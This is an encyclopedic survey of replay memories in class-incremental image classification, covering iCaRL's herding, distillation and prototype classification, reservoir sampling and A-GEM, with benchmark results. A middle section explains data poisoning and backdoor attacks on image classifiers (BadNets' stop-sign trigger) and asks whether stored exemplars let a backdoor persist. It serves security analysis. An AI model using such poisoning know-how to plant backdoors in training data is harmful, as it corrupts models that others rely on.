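# Replay and exemplar memories in class-incremental learning, and their security

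## Learning new classes without losing the old ones

Class-incremental learning is the problem of teaching one classifier new classes in successive batches. A program that sorts photographs of animals might begin with cats and dogs and get cows and horses some months later. It then has to tell all four apart, but by then most of the cat and dog photographs are gone. Ordinary training on the cows and horses wipes out much of what a neural network had learned about cats and dogs, a failure that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One widely used remedy is replay, in which the learner keeps a small store of old examples and trains on them again whenever a new batch arrives. Because these examples go on shaping the classifier long after the rest of their batch is gone, the effects of tampering with them may last as long as they remain in the store.

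Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, made three demands of any algorithm that claims to be class-incremental. It must be able to learn from a stream of data in which examples of different classes turn up at different times. At any moment it must offer a competitive classifier for all the classes seen so far. And its computation and memory must stay bounded, or at least grow very slowly, as the number of classes rises. Without the last demand there would be no problem to solve, since one could keep every example and retrain from scratch each time. (iCaRL, short for Incremental Classifier and Representation Learning, is the replay method that the paper introduced.)

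*Class-incremental learning*, a survey by Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), lists practical reasons for accepting such a restriction: some robots have little storage, the law forbids keeping some health data for long, and retraining large models is costly. The legal reason is also a problem for replay, because a hospital that has to delete its scans can't keep even a hundred of them as exemplars. Some researchers therefore work only on exemplar-free methods, which store no old examples.

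### One set of digits, three problems

Researchers call each batch of new classes, with its training data, a task. How hard a sequence of tasks is depends heavily on what information the learner gets at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three scenarios, all of which can be illustrated with a toy benchmark, Split MNIST. It divides MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each, such as 0 and 1 first, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Suppose that after the last task, the tester shows the network a handwritten 2. An earlier version of the paper, *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019), spells out the three questions the tester could then ask.

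In task-incremental learning, the network is given the image and told that it belongs to the second task, so it only has to decide between 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, the network is not given the task and does not need to identify it, because in every task it decides whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which here means even or odd. The two classes stay the same across tasks, but the digits in them change. In class-incremental learning, the network is given only the image and must identify the digit from all ten.

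Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of inputs, $\mathcal{C}$ the set of tasks and $\mathcal{Y}$ the labels within a task. In the three scenarios, the learner must learn the functions $\mathcal{X}\times\mathcal{C}\to\mathcal{Y}$, $\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{Y}$ and $\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{C}\times\mathcal{Y}$, respectively. Only the last requires predicting the task as well as the label, though in practice most networks predict both at once by choosing from a single list of classes.

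### Why the old classes disappear

Psychologists who used neural networks as models of memory ran into the problem in the late 1980s. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts the experiment by McCloskey and Cohen that made it well known. They taught a network the 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then began teaching it the sums that involve adding two. Within one to five passes over the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually.

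French attributed forgetting to the same feature that makes such networks useful, a single set of weights shared across everything the network has learned. In a modern image classifier, most of the network is a feature extractor $\varphi$, which turns an image $x$ into a vector of numbers. The network also has one vector of output weights $w_y$ for each class $y$, and it picks the class with the largest score $w_y^\top\varphi(x)$. Training on new classes changes $\varphi$ to suit them, but the output weights of the old classes were fitted to the old $\varphi$. As a result, the scores for old classes change, as Rebuffi and colleagues put it, "uncontrollably".

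The new data can't correct this, because it contains no cats and the network therefore never makes an error on a cat that it could learn from. The usual loss function makes matters worse. It is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the right class and $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. Its derivative with respect to the score of any wrong class $k$ is $p_k$, which is positive, so each training step lowers that score. In a batch of cows and horses, "cat" is always a wrong class. Masana and colleagues call the result task-recency bias, meaning that the network assigns images of old classes to the classes it learned last. They also found that, for learners without stored examples, computing the loss over the new classes alone causes significantly less forgetting, which fits this account.

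They also name a difficulty that would remain even if no weight ever drifted, called inter-task confusion. A network that has learned to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, has never been trained to tell 1 from 2.

van de Ven and colleagues trained a network on the five Split MNIST tasks in the ordinary way. In the class-incremental scenario, its final accuracy was 19.89%, with hardly any variation over 20 runs. A network that recognised only the last two digits would score about 20%. The same kind of training scored 84.32% in the task-incremental scenario, where each task has its own output weights that don't change during later tasks, and guessing would give 50%. So the features seem to keep a good deal of usable information about the old digits, and much of the accuracy is lost when old classes are compared with new ones.

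Forgetting can also be shallow in the sense that a network quickly relearns what it has lost. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French describes, measured relearning time and found that it was often very short. Later studies found cases of deeper loss. This matters for replay, which retrains the network on a small amount of old material, whatever that material contains.

### Four kinds of remedy

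Replay mixes old examples, either stored or produced by a generative model, into the training data for each new task. Weight penalties add a term such as $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i(\theta_i^{\text{old}}-\theta_i)^2$ to the loss, so that changing a weight $\theta_i$ increases the loss in proportion to the weight's estimated importance $\Omega_i$ for earlier tasks. Distillation trains the updated network to reproduce outputs of its earlier version. Other methods reserve some parameters for each task or add parameters as tasks arrive. Many learners combine several of these methods, and iCaRL uses both replay and distillation.

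van de Ven and colleagues compared methods of all these kinds on Split MNIST with similar networks and training. The table gives the average final accuracy in per cent for one method of each kind. Elastic weight consolidation is a weight penalty, and Learning without Forgetting applies distillation to the images of the current task and stores none.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
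|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.60 | 71.18 | 21.89 |
| A separate network for each task | 99.57 | – | – |
| Replay of 100 stored examples per class | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 |
| Training on all data at once | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 |

When the tester names the task, every method works and replay has no advantage. In the last column, the weight penalty improves accuracy by less than one percentage point over doing nothing. They hypothesize that this is due to inter-task confusion, because a method that only preserves what the network learned about 0 and 1 does not teach it to tell a 1 from a 2. Replay would, because it trains the network on old and new digits together.

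Results are less stark on Split CIFAR-100, which is harder than MNIST and divides a hundred classes of small colour photographs into ten tasks. Learning without Forgetting reached 25.57%, well above the 7.71% of ordinary training, while replay reached 37.57%. A method that keeps a generative model for each class and no images reached 46.83%. Stored examples are thus one of a few good answers to the class-incremental problem, which matters for the later question of whether a learner could do without them.

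Replay is about as old as the problem of catastrophic forgetting. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the plain version, which alternates old examples with new ones, to a 1990 paper by Roger Ratcliff. Ratcliff, along with McCloskey and Cohen, had drawn attention to the problem. Much of the early work instead tried to make the internal representations of old and new patterns overlap less, for instance by letting only a few units respond to each pattern.

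The case for mixing old and new examples came partly from animal research. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. Relearning the 40-second interval took them as long as if they had never learned it. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly suggested that higher mammals escape catastrophic forgetting because the hippocampus and the neocortex are separate systems. In 2016, Rebuffi and colleagues added a way to use stored examples in a deep network that keeps learning features as well as classes. Earlier methods that met their three requirements had to keep the features fixed.

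### Poisoned data and planted behaviour

The discussion so far assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data. *BadNets* (2017) studied what happens when an attacker can alter some of the images used to train a network to read traffic signs. The attack adds a small mark to pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs. A network trained on these pictures learns to associate the mark with the label "speed limit".

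Poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The mark is called the trigger, and the planted behaviour is called a backdoor. The backdoor appears when the trigger is present and leaves ordinary inputs largely unaffected, so a routine accuracy test may well miss it. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the label the attacker chose. In the traffic-sign experiment, it exceeded 90% for each of the three attacked networks. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

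Sources define "poisoning" differently. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, use "data poisoning" only for attacks meant to lower a model's overall performance, and treat backdoors separately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), counts backdoor poisoning as one of several kinds of poisoning. The wider sense is more useful for discussing memories, since a memory can store a bad example whatever the attacker's aim.

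In an adversarial example, the attacker alters only the input at test time, usually with a slight change that pushes it across the boundary between two classes. A backdoor requires changes to both the model and the input. The two are easy to confuse in the class-incremental literature because adversarial examples can also survive an update. In *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, Kim and Lee (2025) altered images using an early version of a learner and found that many of them still fooled the final version. Their "attack success rate" counts any wrong answer on an image that the network had previously got right. Liu and colleagues tested attacks aimed at one particular wrong answer and found that existing ones often failed after the learner had learned new classes. Neither experiment altered the learner's training data, so neither is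 evidence that a memory carries an attack forward.

### From forgetting to the claim about memory

A backdoor stays in a classifier that never changes, but a class-incremental learner keeps training, and the forgetting that ruins its old classes may ruin the backdoor too. Persistence is how well a backdoor's success rate holds up through later training in which the attacker takes no part. The timing of the attack therefore matters. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (2023) includes tests with poison at the beginning and at the end of the task sequence, and only the early poison is followed by more training. When Guo and colleagues planted three well-known backdoors during the first of five tasks, all three failed after two or three more tasks. Their learner used Learning without Forgetting, which has no exemplar memory.

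It is natural to suspect that a memory would change this result. Replay exists to stop the network from losing what it learned from old data, and the procedure makes no distinction between a lesson that the designer wanted and one that an attacker planted. But a backdoor might also persist with no help from the memory, for example if the weights that carry it happen to change little, or if distillation copies it from each version of the network to the next. A high success rate after the last task is therefore weak evidence about the memory on its own. One would want to compare the learner with an otherwise identical one whose stored examples are clean. The claim that stored data carry poisoning forward holds for a given learner only if each of these four steps does:

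1. Poisoned examples enter the memory. In the Split MNIST experiments the memory kept 100 of roughly 6,000 training images per digit, so a learner can train on poisoned data and store none of them.
2. They stay there. If the memory has a fixed total size, each class must give up places as new classes arrive, and the rule for discarding exemplars decides how long a poisoned one lasts.
3. They influence later training. Replaying them has to leave the network different from what it would have become with clean exemplars in their place.
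4. They change predictions. Triggered inputs must receive the attacker's label more often than they would with a clean memory or, where the attacker only wants to do damage, ordinary inputs must come out wrong more often.

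## How iCaRL stores, replays and classifies

iCaRL puts its exemplars to two uses. It replays them in training, and it compares each image that it has to classify with an average of them. A bad exemplar could therefore reach the predictions by either route, and how far it gets depends on details that later descriptions of the method sometimes get wrong.

Between tasks, iCaRL keeps a network and a set of images. The network consists of the feature extractor $\varphi$, whose output iCaRL always scales to length 1, and the output weights $w_y$. iCaRL stores the images in one ordered list $P_y$ per class, and Rebuffi and colleagues cap their total number at a fixed $K$. They store images rather than feature vectors because every update changes $\varphi$, so stored vectors would soon be out of date.

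The network scores an image $x$ for class $y$ with

$$g_y(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w_y^\top\varphi(x)}},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Each class has its own score and the scores need not add up to one, so an image can score high for both cat and dog. iCaRL uses these scores only for training. Its predictions come from the exemplars.

### Training on new images and exemplars together

Suppose the learner knows classes 1 to $s-1$ and a new task brings classes $s$ to $t$. If cat and dog are classes 1 and 2, and cow and horse are the new classes 3 and 4, then $s=3$ and $t=4$. The index $t$ counts classes, not tasks.

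The learner first puts the new images and all the exemplars into one training set $\mathcal{D}$, whose $i$-th member is an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Before it changes any weights, it runs every image in $\mathcal{D}$ through the network and records the score $q_i^y$ for each old class $y$. Each new cow image therefore gets a cat score and a dog score.

These scores become training targets. van de Ven and Tolias, who wrote their own version of iCaRL, set the method out by giving each image one target $r_i^y$ per class:

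$$r_i^y=\begin{cases} q_i^y & \text{if } y<s\\ 1 & \text{if } y\ge s \text{ and } y=y_i\\ 0 & \text{if } y\ge s \text{ and } y\ne y_i\end{cases}$$

Training then minimises the loss

$$\ell(\Theta)=-\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{y=1}^{t}\Big[r_i^y\log g_y(x_i)+(1-r_i^y)\log\big(1-g_y(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\Theta$ stands for all the weights of the network, both those inside $\varphi$ and the vectors $w_y$. Each term is smallest when the score equals its target. The terms for new classes form an ordinary classification loss, and the terms for old classes are the distillation.

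When iCaRL trains on a stored exemplar, the targets for the old classes are the old network's scores, not the exemplar's label. Suppose the old network scored a stored cat picture 0.8 for cat and 0.3 for dog. If the next update adds cow and horse, the picture's targets are 0.8 for cat, 0.3 for dog, and 0 for both new classes. If the old network had wrongly scored the picture 0.3 for cat and 0.6 for dog, the update would train the new network to repeat that mistake. The label still rules out cow and horse, and it determines which class's list the picture belongs to, which matters when iCaRL classifies.

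Some learners called iCaRL work differently. The one in *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022) trains with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, on both new images and exemplars, and adds distillation, so it uses exemplars' labels as targets. Researchers who want to compare their method with iCaRL have good reason to write their own version, since current releases of TensorFlow, the software library that the original code needs, no longer support that code. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues now offer it only to show how they built the method.

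With the usual loss, every image of a new class, such as cow, pushes down the scores of old classes, such as cat. iCaRL instead uses the recorded scores as targets for the old classes, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $w_y^\top\varphi(x_i)$ is $g_y(x_i)-r_i^y$, the current score minus the recorded one. This is zero at the start of training, when the two scores are equal. Once training on the new classes moves the score, the distillation term pulls it back toward its old value.

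### Choosing exemplars by herding

Once training is over, the learner divides its memory evenly among the $t$ classes that it now knows. Rebuffi and colleagues give each class

$$m=K/t$$

places, up to rounding. With $K=2{,}000$ and ten new classes per task, each class has 200 places after the first task, 100 after the second and 20 after the tenth. The learner cuts every old list to $m$ images and then draws up a list of $m$ images for each new class. The images that it cuts have taken part in the training that has just ended, so a discarded exemplar influences the network one last time before it goes.

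Old classes quickly become scarce in the training data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so in the tenth task the learner trains on 500 images of each new class and about 22 of each of the 90 old ones. Every class needs at least one exemplar, so a memory of $K$ images can't cover more than $K$ classes. If more storage becomes available, the learner can discard fewer exemplars and does not need to retrain.

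Herding draws up the list for a new class one image at a time. Let $X$ be the set of that class's training images, and let $\mu$ be the average of their feature vectors under the newly trained $\varphi$. If $p_1,\dots,p_{k-1}$ are already on the list, the next exemplar is

$$p_k=\underset{x\in X}{\operatorname{argmin}}\left\|\,\mu-\frac{1}{k}\Big[\varphi(x)+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\varphi(p_j)\Big]\right\|.$$

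The expression after the minus sign is the list's average if $x$ were added, and $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary distance. So herding picks the image that brings the list's average closest to the class average. Rebuffi and colleagues took the procedure from Welling, who had shown that it needs fewer samples than random selection to approximate a distribution well.

This one-dimensional example of herding omits the scaling to length 1. Three images have features 0, 2 and 7, so their mean is 3. Herding picks 2 first because it is closest to the mean. Adding 0 next would give an average of 1, which is 2 away from the mean, while adding 7 would give 4.5, which is only 1.5 away. Herding therefore picks 7 second and 0 last. Ranking the images by their own distance from the mean would instead give the order 2, 0, 7, because 0 is 3 away and 7 is 4 away.

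Herding will select an image far from the centre of the class if it balances the images already on the list. Ranking by closeness never selects images for balance, so it can fill the memory with typical images that all lie to one side of the centre.

Several later papers describe herding incorrectly. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* and Huo and van Zyl's *Incremental Class Learning using Variational Autoencoders with Similarity Learning* (2021) both present it as keeping the $m$ images closest to the class mean. *Improving Replay Sample Selection and Storage for Less Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2023) prints a formula that uses the running average, but then explains it as choosing the samples closest to the mean. The code behind these papers may not follow the descriptions. Still, two learners described as using herding may store different images, and may differ in how likely they are to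 store a poisoned one.

The printed formula is flawed because it allows the same image to be chosen more than once. In the example, choosing 2 again would keep the average at 2, only 1 away from the mean, so 2 would be chosen over 7. In the accompanying text, each step adds one more training example to the set, so reuse was probably not intended. *Uniform Herding* (Subedi, 2026) excludes images already chosen.

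### Why the list can shrink without the old data

When a list has to shrink, the learner drops images from the end. It does this without inspecting the images or needing the class mean $\mu$, which it could no longer compute because most of the class's training data is gone.

This works because the choice of $p_k$ depends only on the images before it, not on the final length of the list. The first 100 images in a list of 200 are the same 100 herding would have picked if it had stopped there. Shortening the list later therefore gives the same result as choosing a shorter list at the start, with the features the learner had at that point.

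This convenience can make the exemplars' average slightly less accurate. In the one-dimensional example, the best pair is 0 and 7, whose average of 3.5 is 0.5 from the mean. Herding can't choose this pair because it must begin with the best single image. If it did choose the pair, cutting the list to one image would leave either 0 or 7, both far from the class mean of 3. A longer list isn't always better either, since herding's average is 1 away from the mean with one exemplar and 1.5 away with two.

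A more serious weakness is that iCaRL herds each class only once, when it arrives, but every later update changes the features $\varphi$. Javed and Shafait (2018), in *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning*, point out that the average of the chosen images may be close to the class mean before an update but not after it. Subedi addresses this by keeping a pool of up to three times as many images as the learner replays and herding every class again after each task. The learner must then store more old data than its nominal budget.

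In iCaRL itself, an exemplar's position on the list determines how long it stays. The image in first place stays as long as its class has any exemplars. In the CIFAR-100 schedule with ten classes per task, an image from the first task that ranks between 101 and 200 is used in one later round of training, while an image in the top 20 is used in all nine later rounds.

### Classifying with prototypes

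To classify an image, iCaRL averages the features of each class's exemplars, which gives the class's prototype,

$$\mu_y=\frac{1}{|P_y|}\sum_{p\in P_y}\varphi(p),$$

where $|P_y|$ is the number of exemplars on the list. It scales the prototype to length 1 and then chooses the class whose prototype is nearest:

$$y^*=\underset{y=1,\dots,t}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\|\varphi(x)-\mu_y\|.$$

After each update, the learner recomputes the prototypes by passing the images in the shortened old lists and the new lists through the current $\varphi$. The prototypes therefore change with the features.

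When $\varphi(x)$ and $\mu_y$ have length 1, the squared distance $\|\varphi(x)-\mu_y\|^2$ equals $2-2\mu_y^\top\varphi(x)$, so the nearest prototype is the one with the largest $\mu_y^\top\varphi(x)$. The network's own rule, which picks the largest $w_y^\top\varphi(x)$, has the same form but uses output weights instead of prototypes. Rebuffi and colleagues saw an advantage in using prototypes because prototypes, unlike output weights, change automatically when $\varphi$ changes.

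Huo and van Zyl misdescribe this rule too, saying that iCaRL assigns an image to the class of the single nearest exemplar. Suppose one class has exemplars at 2 and 7 and another has exemplars at 8 and 9. A new image at 7 coincides with an exemplar of the first class, but the prototypes are 4.5 and 8.5, so iCaRL assigns the image to the second class. A single exemplar affects a prediction only through its class's average, and its weight in that average grows from 1/200 to 1/20 as the exemplar lists shrink.

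### The 2017 tests on CIFAR-100

Rebuffi and colleagues proposed a test for class-incremental learning because no standard one existed. They put the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in a random order, trained on them in batches of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50, and after each batch tested the learner on every class seen so far. The average of these accuracies is called the average incremental accuracy. They repeated this with ten class orders. The network was a 32-layer ResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained for 70 passes through the data on each batch, and the memory held up to 2,000 images.

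With ten classes per batch, iCaRL reached an average incremental accuracy of 64.1%. The same network trained on all the data at once classified 68.6% of the test images correctly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 68.6% is accuracy on all 100 classes, whereas iCaRL's average includes early tests with only 10 or 20 classes to choose from. For the same reason, iCaRL's average of 68.6% with 50 classes per batch does not mean that it matched the network trained on all the data.

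Later work shows that iCaRL's average accuracy can be well above its final accuracy. The iCaRL variant in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, which had 7,431 exemplars, averaged 70.94%, but its accuracy fell from 90.40% after the first ten classes to 58.52% after all hundred. Subedi re-implemented iCaRL with 2,000 exemplars and a different network and measured 42.33% at the end of the sequence.

iCaRL's rivals in 2017 were three simpler learners. One trained on each new batch in the ordinary way. Another froze its feature extractor after the first batch, and the last used distillation without exemplars, in the manner of Learning without Forgetting. iCaRL beat all of them, by more when the batches were smaller. It also came out ahead on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, with up to 1,000 classes and 20,000 exemplars.

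The learners also made different kinds of mistakes. After the last batch, the network with ordinary training assigned every test image to one of the ten newest classes. The learner with frozen features was biased towards the first ten classes, and distillation alone was biased towards recent ones. iCaRL's errors were spread almost evenly, and Rebuffi and colleagues concluded from this that it "does not suffer from catastrophic forgetting".

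A learner can lose accuracy on old classes without favoring new ones. Subedi measured how far iCaRL's accuracy on each old task had fallen from its peak by the end, and found an average drop of 24.87 percentage points. Some of that drop is unavoidable because the learner has to choose among more and more classes, and the measure does not separate this from forgetting.

### What each component contributes

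Rebuffi and colleagues also removed parts of iCaRL to measure how much each contributed to accuracy. The table gives average incremental accuracy in per cent. The "network scores" variant trains with exemplars and distillation but predicts the class with the highest $g_y(x)$. The "no distillation" variant still trains with exemplars and classifies with prototypes. In the last column, the prototypes are averages over all the training images of each class, which a real class-incremental learner would not have.

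| Classes per batch | iCaRL | Network scores | No distillation | Exemplars in training only | Distillation only | True class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0 | 36.6 | 57.6 | 57.0 | 11.7 | 59.3 |
| 5 | 61.2 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 32.6 | 62.1 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 44.4 | 64.5 |
| 20 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 60.5 | 54.4 | 67.5 |
| 50 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 68.7 |

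Replaying exemplars makes the largest difference. Comparing "network scores" with "distillation only" isolates this effect, since both learners use distillation and classify in the same way, but only "network scores" trains on exemplars. Exemplars add 24.9 percentage points with two classes per batch, 14.9 with ten and just 3.7 with 50. With 50 classes per batch, distillation alone does better than exemplars alone.

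The number of classes per batch helps to explain this. With two classes per batch, the 2,000 images in a full memory outnumber the 1,000 new ones, and the memory has room for every training image of the first four classes. A learner without exemplars goes through 49 updates with no old images. With 50 classes per batch, there is only one such update, and the 25,000 new images far outnumber the 2,000 exemplars.

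The effect of distillation depends on the classifier and the number of classes per batch. When the learner classifies by prototypes, distillation raises accuracy by 4.2 points with ten classes per batch and 3.3 with five. With two, it lowers accuracy by 0.6 points, which may be noise. When the learner classifies by network scores, adding distillation to replay lowers accuracy from 57.0% to 36.6% with two classes per batch and from 56.7% to 50.9% with five, but raises it with ten or more.

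That pattern casts doubt on the original argument for prototypes. With two classes per batch, iCaRL is 20.4 points more accurate when it classifies with prototypes instead of the network's output scores. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to the many changes in the features, which prototypes adjust to and output weights do not. But the features change just as often without distillation, and prototypes are then only 0.6 points better. Much of their value with small batches seems to come from avoiding a fault that distillation introduces into the output weights.

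Javed and Shafait came to a similar view by experiment. In their example, an old class is "whale" and all the new classes are land animals. The old network gives each new image a whale score near zero, so distillation trains the updated network, thousands of times over, to predict that whales hardly ever occur. They softened the targets by dividing the network's raw scores by a temperature of 3 before turning them into probabilities. With two classes per batch, the network's own predictions then reached 58.21%, against 57.80% for prototypes. Rescaling the outputs to correct for how rarely each class appeared in the targets also closed the gap between the two.

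It is less clear whether softer targets solve the problem in general. Subedi used a temperature of 2 in a related method with a different output layer, and classifying by the network's scores still gave a final accuracy 10.46 points lower than classifying by prototypes. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

Javed and Shafait concluded that iCaRL works mainly because of distillation on the exemplars. They reached this conclusion by elimination, since their experiments tested herding and prototypes. The 2017 table does not fit it well. Removing distillation from iCaRL lowers accuracy by 4.2 points with ten classes per batch but does not change it with two. A learner that only replays its exemplars, with neither distillation nor prototypes, still reaches 58.1% and 57.0% in those two settings.

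The value of herding is the most doubtful of all. Rebuffi and colleagues argued for it by comparing iCaRL's prototypes with the true class means. With ten classes per batch, the true means reached 64.5% accuracy, only 0.4 points more than iCaRL. With two classes per batch, the gap was 2.3 points. In a separate test of memory size, iCaRL and the true means performed about equally once the memory held 1,000 images. These results show that a small set of exemplars can stand in for the whole class, but Rebuffi and colleagues didn't compare herding with random selection, so it's unclear whether herding has to choose the set.

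Choosing exemplars at random should work fairly well. The average of $m$ random images is typically $1/\sqrt{m}$ times as far from the class mean as a single image is, or about 22% as far for 20 images. When Javed and Shafait removed herding and changed nothing else, they found no significant difference, and they report that another group had also failed to reproduce the benefit. Herding may help more if the learner repeats it as the features change. Subedi's method does this after every task, and replacing herding with random selection lowered its final accuracy by 2.39 points, though Subedi does not consider the estimate reliable because it comes from three runs.

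## Other replay memories and how much they help

Later replay methods differ from iCaRL in what they store, how they select it and how they use it in training. The simplest version, plain replay (also called experience replay), stores labelled images, often picked at random, and mixes them into the training data. It is surprisingly hard to beat, and much of what the more elaborate methods add compensates for a memory that is too small.

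### What the memory can hold

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 150,528 bytes uncompressed, so 20,000 ImageNet exemplars take up about 3 GB, by the count in *No Forgetting Learning* (2025). *Autoencoder-Based Hybrid Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) saves space by storing the output of an encoder network, which is at least ten times smaller than the image. A decoder turns it back into an image for training. The method assumes that a learner needs good images to learn a class but can remember it from slightly degraded ones. Training takes as long as before, because the learner still goes through the same number of images.

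Another option, called latent replay, is to store features from a middle layer of the network and replay them into the layers above. In *Towards Experience Replay for Class-Incremental Learning in Fully-Binary Networks* (2025), this fits 13 times as many samples into the same space and leaves 90% fewer parameters to update. However, the layers below must stay fixed, or the stored features would go out of date. The learner also can't use the usual method of cropping or mirroring each image to add variety.

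Storing more samples doesn't always improve accuracy. *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks* (Belouadah, Popescu and Kanellos, 2020) tested REMIND, a latent-replay method that compresses features so heavily that all 1.2 million ImageNet training images fit in the space of 20,000 ordinary ones. The study measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five best guesses. With ten batches of classes, REMIND scored 80.9% on ImageNet, against 79.3% for iCaRL and 85.5% for BiC, a replay method that corrects the bias towards recent classes. On CIFAR-100, REMIND scored 60.7%, against 66.5% for iCaRL, probably because its fixed layers had been trained on only ten classes.

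A memory can also hold the network's past outputs. Dark Experience Replay stores each image with the raw scores the network gave it at the time, which *CIFNet* (2025) describes as a soft distillation signal from past states of the model. Its abbreviation, DER, also stands for Dynamically Expandable Representation, an unrelated method that stores ordinary exemplars and adds a new feature extractor for every task. Comparisons of class-incremental methods often use "DER" without spelling it out, so readers may need to check which method it refers to.

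Generative replay stores no old examples and instead trains a generative model alongside the classifier. When a new task arrives, the old generator produces images of earlier classes, the old classifier can label them, and the new classifier and generator both train on a mix of generated and new images. Each generator therefore trains partly on its predecessor's output, so errors can build up. Masana and colleagues wrote in 2020 that generators still handled complex images poorly and that the approach worked mainly on simple datasets. Recent versions use diffusion models, which produce much better samples, according to *DRDN* (2026).

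### Which examples get a place

Herding needs all the images of a class at once. Online learners see each example only once and may not know when a task ends, so they often use reservoir sampling instead. The first $B$ items fill the memory. After that, when the $n$-th item arrives, the learner draws a random whole number from 1 to $n$. If the number is $B$ or less, the new item replaces the item in that position. Otherwise, the learner discards it. The $n$-th item enters the memory with probability $B/n$.

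Every earlier item has the same probability of being in the memory at that point. To see why, suppose this is true after $n$ items. The next item enters with probability $B/(n+1)$ and then replaces any particular stored item with probability $1/B$, so a stored item survives with probability $1-1/(n+1)=n/(n+1)$. The probability that an earlier item is still in the memory is then

$$\frac{B}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{B}{n+1},$$

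which is the rule for $n+1$ items.

The rule gives every item the same chance of being kept, so larger classes get more places in the memory. A class with $n_c$ of the $n$ items gets $Bn_c/n$ of the $B$ places on average. Suppose the memory holds 100 images and the stream has contained 10,000, including 5,000 cats and 50 otters. On average, cats get 50 places and otters get half a place. The chance that the memory holds no otters is about $(1-100/10{,}000)^{50}$, or 61%. iCaRL would give both classes the same number of places.

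A third method keeps the images that the network classifies with the least confidence, on the theory that they show where the boundaries between classes lie. Masana and colleagues found that this worked badly on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks and 2,000 exemplars. The final accuracy of plain replay was 37.1% with random exemplars, 36.5% with herded ones, 29.0% with the images classified with the most confidence, and 21.8% with those classified with the least. A set of only hard cases or only easy ones probably represents the class poorly.

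In the same tests, BiC reached 42.9% with herding and 39.9% with random selection. Belouadah and colleagues compared the two rules on four datasets and found that herding usually helps, by an amount that depends on the size of the memory. With 20,000 exemplars for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, herding raised iCaRL's top-5 accuracy from 77.9% to 79.3%. With 5,000 exemplars, or five per class, the gain was larger, from 65.3% to 71.0%. BiC gained only 1.1 points with 5,000 exemplars. iCaRL's larger gain with the smaller memory fits its use of prototypes, since an average of five random images is much rougher than an average of 20. Memory size may also explain why Javed and Shafait, who stored more exemplars per class, saw no significant difference between the rules.

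### What training does with the memory

Experience replay trains on the stored examples directly. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) instead uses them to restrict how the network updates on new data. It stores separate exemplars for each earlier task and chooses updates intended not to increase the loss on any task's exemplars. Averaged GEM (A-GEM) requires less computation because it replaces the separate restrictions with a single one.

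Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the new examples and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient on a random sample from the memory. A small step along $-g$ changes the loss on the memory sample by an amount proportional to $-g^\top g_{\text{ref}}$. If $g^\top g_{\text{ref}}$ is zero or positive, the step does no harm and A-GEM takes it. If it is negative, A-GEM uses

$$\tilde g=g-\frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

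instead. This removes the harmful part, since $\tilde g^\top g_{\text{ref}}=0$. For example, if $g=(1,-1)$ and $g_{\text{ref}}=(0,1)$, the network moves along $(1,0)$ only.

A-GEM therefore uses its memory only to block changes to the network. If the network already confuses cats with cows, replay trains it to stop, whereas A-GEM only tries to keep the loss on the stored cats from getting worse. Masana and colleagues report a later study in which simply training on the stored examples outperformed both GEM and A-GEM.

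Distillation is the other common use. Dark Experience Replay adds a term $\alpha\|h(x)-z\|^2$ to the loss, where $h(x)$ is the network's current vector of raw scores for a stored image $x$, $z$ is the target vector stored with it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. The target stays as it was when the image entered the memory. iCaRL instead records new targets before every update, so its targets for an old image can drift over several updates.

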